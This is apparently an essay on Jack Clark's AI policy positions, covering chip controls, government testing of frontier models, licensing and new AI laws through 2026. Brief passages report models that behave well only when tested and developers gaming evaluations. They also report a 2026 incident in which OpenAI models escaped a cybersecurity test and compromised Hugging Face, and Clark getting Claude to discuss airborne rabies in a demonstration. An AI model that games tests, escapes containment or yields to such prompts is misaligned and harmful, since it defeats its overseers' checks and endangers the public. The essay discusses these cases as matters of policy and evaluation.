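The case for controlling compute is that chips are easier to control than the other inputs to AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, and many people can use them at once. Chips are physical objects that officials can count, and each can be in only one place at a time. The supply chain is also extremely concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the most advanced machines that TSMC depends on. Governments can therefore regulate a few companies and a modest number of large data centres instead of monitoring every programmer.

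Supporters of such controls denied that they would pick winners, arguing that a limit on everyone favours no company. That holds for a flat ban above a threshold, but less so for a licensing system, because officials decide who may cross the threshold and established companies can best afford the lawyers. Critics also warned of a global surveillance state. Supporters replied that a tracking system could report chips only when someone gathered enough of them for a large training run. That may be technically possible, but a government might choose a more intrusive system.

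Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture and had signed the pause letter, pressed Clark in the replies. Clark said he would support a real global ban on training frontier models, but he saw no way to get one that others would not undermine, and he thought people were discounting other approaches. As an alternative, he favored having governments test and measure the models. But testing can't stop a dangerous model unless somebody has the power to act on the results.

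China is the best available test of Clark's claim that workarounds would defeat chip restrictions, because the United States was already restricting chip exports to China when he posted his thread. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of China's largest for AI, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Two sites can't show how the countries compare overall, and China might have trailed even without the restrictions. Still, China has ample money and strong engineers and has not been able to work around its chip shortage, which counts against Clark's claim.

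The state of open-weight models supports his view. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), reported that on 3 December the leading open-weight model on one independent index was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, and chip rules can't recall weights once they are public. But even a short lead matters, because at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a six-month lead amounts to roughly a threefold difference in the length of task a model can handle. So restricting chips seems to gain time, and the value of that time depends on what governments and developers do with it.

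### Clark's later views on stopping AI

Clark's doubts about strong controls later broadened into a worry about state power. In a June 2024 passage quoted by Willison (2024), he called policy "a ratchet" and warned that any power given to governments today would be "the floor of their power in the future". This is wrong as a general rule, because governments sometimes give up such powers. President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs in October 2023, and President Trump revoked that order fifteen months later. Clark's caution makes more sense for powers that come with a permanent agency or a physical system for tracking chips, which are harder to dismantle than a reporting rule.

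In *Import AI 410* (2025) he returned to the problem from his 2023 short story and wrote about "eschatological" AI policy, meaning proposals from people who think AI could literally end the world. He thought such people often don't notice how strange they sound to officials who are dealing with wars and weak economies. They are asking for sacrifices now to prevent something that nobody has yet seen. His point is about persuasion and leaves open whether the danger is real. It helps explain why a one-sentence warning could attract hundreds of eminent signatures without producing an agreed policy.

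A few months later, in *Import AI 421* (2025), Clark discussed a paper on technical means of halting dangerous AI work, such as keeping track of chips and monitoring large clusters. He thought it was bad that society could not stop the development of a superintelligence even if it wanted to. This doesn't contradict the June thread, because having the means to restrict chips in an emergency is different from withholding chips now. But many of these means depend on controlling hardware, and a government that waits for an emergency to build them will probably be too late.

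By July 2026 Clark was willing to sign a public statement on the subject, *Pacing the Frontier*, which was open to employees of the frontier AI companies. A copy of the signatory list made by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) includes Clark and Dario Amodei among 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic staff made up 533 of the total and OpenAI staff 330. Fortune (2026), in what appears to be a report on the same statement, described a call for international coordination in building the necessary tools. It also noted the long-standing objection that a pause would give China an advantage, and that some experts favour a deal like those on nuclear arms, with verification and limits on both sides.

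By then the US government had shown that it could stop a frontier model, at least at home. According to Fortune, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Officials acted with few published rules and little transparency. Their approach was much closer to the "wild overreaction" by the state that Clark had predicted in March 2023 than to the audited, international pause that the letter's signatories had asked for that month.

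## Government testing and measurement of frontier models

Clark had been arguing for government testing for almost two years when he offered it as an alternative to chip limits in June 2023. He first set out the idea with Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that AI kept surprising governments because they had no regular source of information about it. Officials used inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but for AI they mostly convened experts when a problem came up, which was too slow.

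The plan had two parts, measurement and monitoring. Measurement meant gathering information to reduce uncertainty, for example about whether a system is fair. Monitoring meant repeating the measurement over time so officials could see changes.

Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments first measure products already on sale by testing them on prepared datasets. NIST's face recognition test, which covered more than a hundred systems in 2019, already worked this way. They wanted such tests to run continuously because developers keep updating their products.

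Governments would also follow new AI abilities through research papers, public benchmarks, and the amounts of data and compute behind each result. For example, researchers have made harder versions of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, some using confusing photographs and others using cartoons and sculptures of familiar things. A government that tracked scores on both the original and harder versions would learn whether reliability was keeping up with accuracy.

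Civil servants would choose the questions and keep control of the datasets and tools, while universities and companies did specialised work under contract. Governments could use the results to check that products complied with the law, to rank them for fairness, to direct research money, and to get early warning of risks. Whittlestone and Clark recommended starting with small pilot projects that each met a specific policy need, because they feared that a government would set up a measurement body whose findings never reached the people making decisions.

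They also said that governments should not seek more access to a company's systems than an ordinary customer has. This made the plan inexpensive and hard to object to. But under this limit, a government could test a frontier model only after its release, too late to influence the decision to release it. Clark and Anthropic's 2023 proposals went well beyond this limit.

### Why developers can't predict what a model will do

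Clark's technical case for testing comes from *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic paper that he co-wrote. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, averaged over a very wide range of material. As compute *C* grows, with data and model size growing in proportion, the loss falls roughly as *aC*^(−*b*), where *a* and *b* are constants. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by about the same percentage, so developers can estimate a larger model's loss before training it.

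Particular abilities don't follow this curve. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the average for a season.

Part of that jump may come from the scoring, which gives no credit for a partly correct answer. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*³. Raising *p* from 0.2 to 0.43 and then to 0.93 takes the score from 0.8% to 8% and then to 80%. So a steady improvement can look like a sudden one, and testers who gave partial credit might have predicted the jump. This supports Clark's call for better measurement, although the testers would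 also have needed to know that addition was worth testing.

Testers often don't know what to test, because people can type anything into these models. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, adapted GPT-3 for role-playing, but players found ways to make it discuss any subject. Testing it only as a game would have missed most of what it could do.

### How Clark pressed the case in 2023

In March 2023 Clark described his team's work in a comment that a colleague posted for him because he was ill. He was outlining the Whittlestone plan to policymakers and briefing them on the paper about predictability. His team had also spent a lot of time on NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. He expected companies and universities to do much of the research on testing, and thought NIST was well placed to turn some of it into standards and spread the results across government.

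He also described showing Claude to members of Congress. He always broke the model during such demonstrations, and he recalled that this time he got it to play along with a question about making rabies airborne. The demonstration was more informative than the conclusion Anthropic's model had written for his Senate testimony six months earlier, because it showed officials a failure. Clark was open about his motives, saying he expected policymakers to later give more weight to labs that had "showed up" before it was strategic to do so.

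In April Anthropic asked Congress to raise NIST's AI funding by $15 million over the 2023 level, $5 million of which NIST had already requested. The money would pay for shared tests and testbeds. Clark admitted in VentureBeat's *As AI risk grows, Anthropic calls for NIST funding boost* that it was "a little weird" for a company like his to propose this. He said that without public money, evaluation would be "solely driven by industry actors". The $15 million was less than a sixth of what Schneier and Sanders thought it cost to train one competitive language model.

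Even so, NIST remained short of money. A 2024 spending bill included $15 million for its AI standards work, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking AI Provisions in FY 2024 Appropriations Bills*. But Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, reported that a coalition objected to recent cuts the following year and urged Congress to meet NIST's request for $48 million. According to another letter published by Public Knowledge (2025), many of NIST's buildings were in disrepair and researchers were relying on makeshift solutions.

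*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) set out the most detailed plan for testing frontier models. Its 21 authors included Clark and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They proposed testing whether a model could do serious harm, for example by helping to build a weapon, and separately whether it was inclined to. They recommended that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming somebody misused it or it pursued goals of its own.

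Developers would study smaller models for warning signs before training a new one, test the new model at intervals during training, and delay or pause training if the results were bad enough. Outside researchers and auditors would examine the model before release, and monitoring would continue afterwards. Governments could require the audits and bar the release of models that posed extreme risks.

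In June, Anthropic responded to a US agency's April request for comment. Its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) called for a confidential register of large training runs and for outside red teaming as a condition of releasing advanced models. It also proposed that developers halt deployment and notify regulators if a model exceeded a risk threshold and the safeguards were inadequate. These proposals went well beyond a budget increase. They were the company's position, but Clark led the team responsible for policy.

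In *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, Clark (2023) told the UN Security Council on 18 July that governments could not leave AI "solely to private sector actors". He asked the diplomats to think of AI as a kind of labour that was getting cheaper and more capable, and that companies could sell at the speed of a computer. He asked why AI should not go through rigorous tests, as people do before they work in the emergency services or the military. He thought the most useful work was on ways to test what these systems could do and how they might fail.

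When he published the speech, Clark added that a society that made AI safe but left power over it concentrated might become too unstable to benefit. Testing reduces companies' information advantage over governments, but it does little to spread that power because the companies still own the models. According to Digital Watch's *Insights from UN Security Council's AI meeting, key takeaways* (2023), Russia's representative raised the more basic question of whether AI was the Council's business, and wanted several years of expert discussion first.

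No post by Clark about the March account, the NIST memo, the May paper, the June comment or the speech has been found. His 25 June thread on chips is the main surviving argument for testing that he made on X in these months.

### What tests miss

Anthropic's June comment acknowledged weaknesses in existing tests. Multiple-choice tests are easy to score, but people don't usually give chatbots multiple-choice questions. They are also slow to build; BBQ, a test of social bias, took about two and a half person-years. Outside auditors need a standard procedure to compare models, but different models respond best to different styles of prompt. Red teamers may miss a dangerous ability that a model has. Automated scoring also introduces errors, and one widely used toxicity detector flagged harmless African American Vernacular English as toxic.

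Shevlane and colleagues added that a model able to recognise a test might behave well only during the test. Developers might also train models to pass particular tests, much as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests. A test can therefore prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one. This makes tests a better basis for stopping a release than for certifying that one is safe, and a rule based on a risk threshold requires both.

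Testing is also getting harder as models improve, which is why METR had to replace its original tasks with longer ones. Testers have to design these tasks and work out how long they take people. If time horizons kept growing at METR's latest rate, by November 2027 testers would need tasks ten times as long, or about 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks). A public agency with NIST's budget problems would struggle to keep up.

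*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, accepts that benchmarks often miss important abilities. In addition to testing, it recommends requiring developers to report capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and protecting employees who raise concerns. An employee may know about a danger that no test covers. But such reports depend on someone inside the company noticing a problem, so they can supplement testing but not replace it.

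The tests themselves can do harm. In 2023 Shevlane and colleagues warned that a badly managed test of whether a model could spread itself might let it do so. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts a similar incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

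### Licensing and the charge of regulatory capture

A licence is the obvious way to give officials the power to act on test results. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the Senate that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. *AI labs' statements on governance* includes his testimony. At the same hearing the psychologist Gary Marcus called for a safety review like the one for new medicines, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*.

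Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, replied in July with *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). Howard argued that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer, can't guarantee that no one will use it to do harm. A rule that only safe models may be released would therefore keep the full models in the hands of a few companies and governments. If AI became as powerful as the rule's supporters feared, those few would have enormous power over everyone else. He preferred to regulate harmful uses.

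Regulating uses works well when the harm is limited and the courts can deal with it afterwards, but badly when a single use could help somebody build a biological weapon. Howard's point about power, however, is close to what Clark told the UN in the same month, and it counts against Anthropic's June proposal. A company that must pass outside red teaming before release needs permission in practice, whether or not the law calls it a licence. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) rejected licensing as impractical and anti-competitive, but called for enforceable standards and a dedicated regulator. That would avoid a permit for every developer, though the regulator would still have to decide which models met the standards.

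David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking this power for itself. His October 2025 post on X followed a speech in which Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature", according to PYMNTS. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* quotes Sacks as saying the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed it for a wave of state laws that hurt start-ups. Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack "perplexing" and that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas.

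Sacks had some grounds for suspicion. Large companies can more easily afford safety testing, and Anthropic said in a June 2023 comment that nearly all the people skilled in red teaming worked at private labs. Clark had also acknowledged that helping officials early would win influence later. But rules can exempt small companies. As The Paypers explained in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's law covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so its costs fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals.

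Clark and Sacks also meant different things by capture. Sacks meant rules that shut out competitors, while Clark had warned the UN that companies would dominate regulation if no one else could measure the technology. A well-funded public testing agency would reduce the danger Clark described but do little about the one Sacks described. Sacks was still making the charge in August 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models that summer, which suggests that any attempt it was making to capture the federal government had achieved little.

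### Clark's retrospective of June 2024

By then Clark had publicly turned against much of what AI policy specialists were proposing. He did so on the fifth anniversary of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had at first released only in part, for fear of misuse. Clark (2024) wrote in *Import AI 375* that all the misuses OpenAI had predicted, including fake news and spam, had happened, but much later than expected, with far better models, and that they seemed to do less damage. The most disruptive use was probably low-grade content written for money, which OpenAI had not foreseen. Clark suspected that holding the model back had also led more people to copy it, because they wanted to prove OpenAI wrong.

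He concluded that people who understand a technology can often predict what it will do, but are poor at predicting when, on what scale and how severely. He therefore distrusted policies designed for one imagined future, including licences, a worldwide halt and new agencies that could obstruct releases. In this essay he called policy "a ratchet" and gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a cautionary example, blaming it for apparently discouraging reactor construction.

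Measurement was the main idea Clark kept. In its 2019 post about GPT-2, OpenAI had already asked governments to monitor AI's capabilities and effects, and Clark thought this would be useful however the technology turned out. That is mostly right, because a testing team costs less and is easier to close than a licensing agency. But Shevlane and colleagues had pointed out that questions for testing dangerous knowledge could also help somebody train a dangerous model, and that strong results might push competitors to rush.

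A policy that helps in every future may be too weak for the worst ones. Clark conceded that "significant regulatory actions" might be necessary if AI kept improving as he expected, which it has. By March 2025, Anthropic had gone further and asked the White House to require testing before release once models reached ASL-3, a level on the company's own risk scale, according to a summary in *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*.

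### What governments can do now

In November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute, the bodies closest to what Whittlestone and Clark proposed. The American one was part of NIST, which Lawfare noted at the time lacked the funding to do the job well. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their staff test frontier models, sometimes before release, which is more access than Whittlestone and Clark asked for in 2021. But neither government gave its institute the legal power to demand a model or block a release, so the testing began by agreement with the companies.

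Newer laws and bills go further. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the European Commission's powers, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) covers the Illinois law, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the federal bills.

| Law or proposal | What it requires or allows | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protections | In force since January 2026 |
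| New York RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar rules, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | The Commission may evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers | Powers in force since 2 August 2026 |
| Three federal proposals | A regulator in the Commerce Department, which could block dangerous models | Not law |

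The state laws mostly make companies report on themselves. This gives officials more information but not the ability to check it, which Clark wanted them to have. The Illinois audits will help, though private auditors may carry them out. Only the EU both does its own testing and has the power to act on the results, and the extent of that power is still uncertain. OpenAI told European regulators about the July escape, but some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers that kind of test, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

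The federal proposals differ most in how much power they would give officials. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, which is close to the licensing that Clark opposed in 2024. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, whereas Whittlestone and Clark had asked only for the access an ordinary customer has. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and at METR's latest rate, the length of task that models can handle would double five times in that period.
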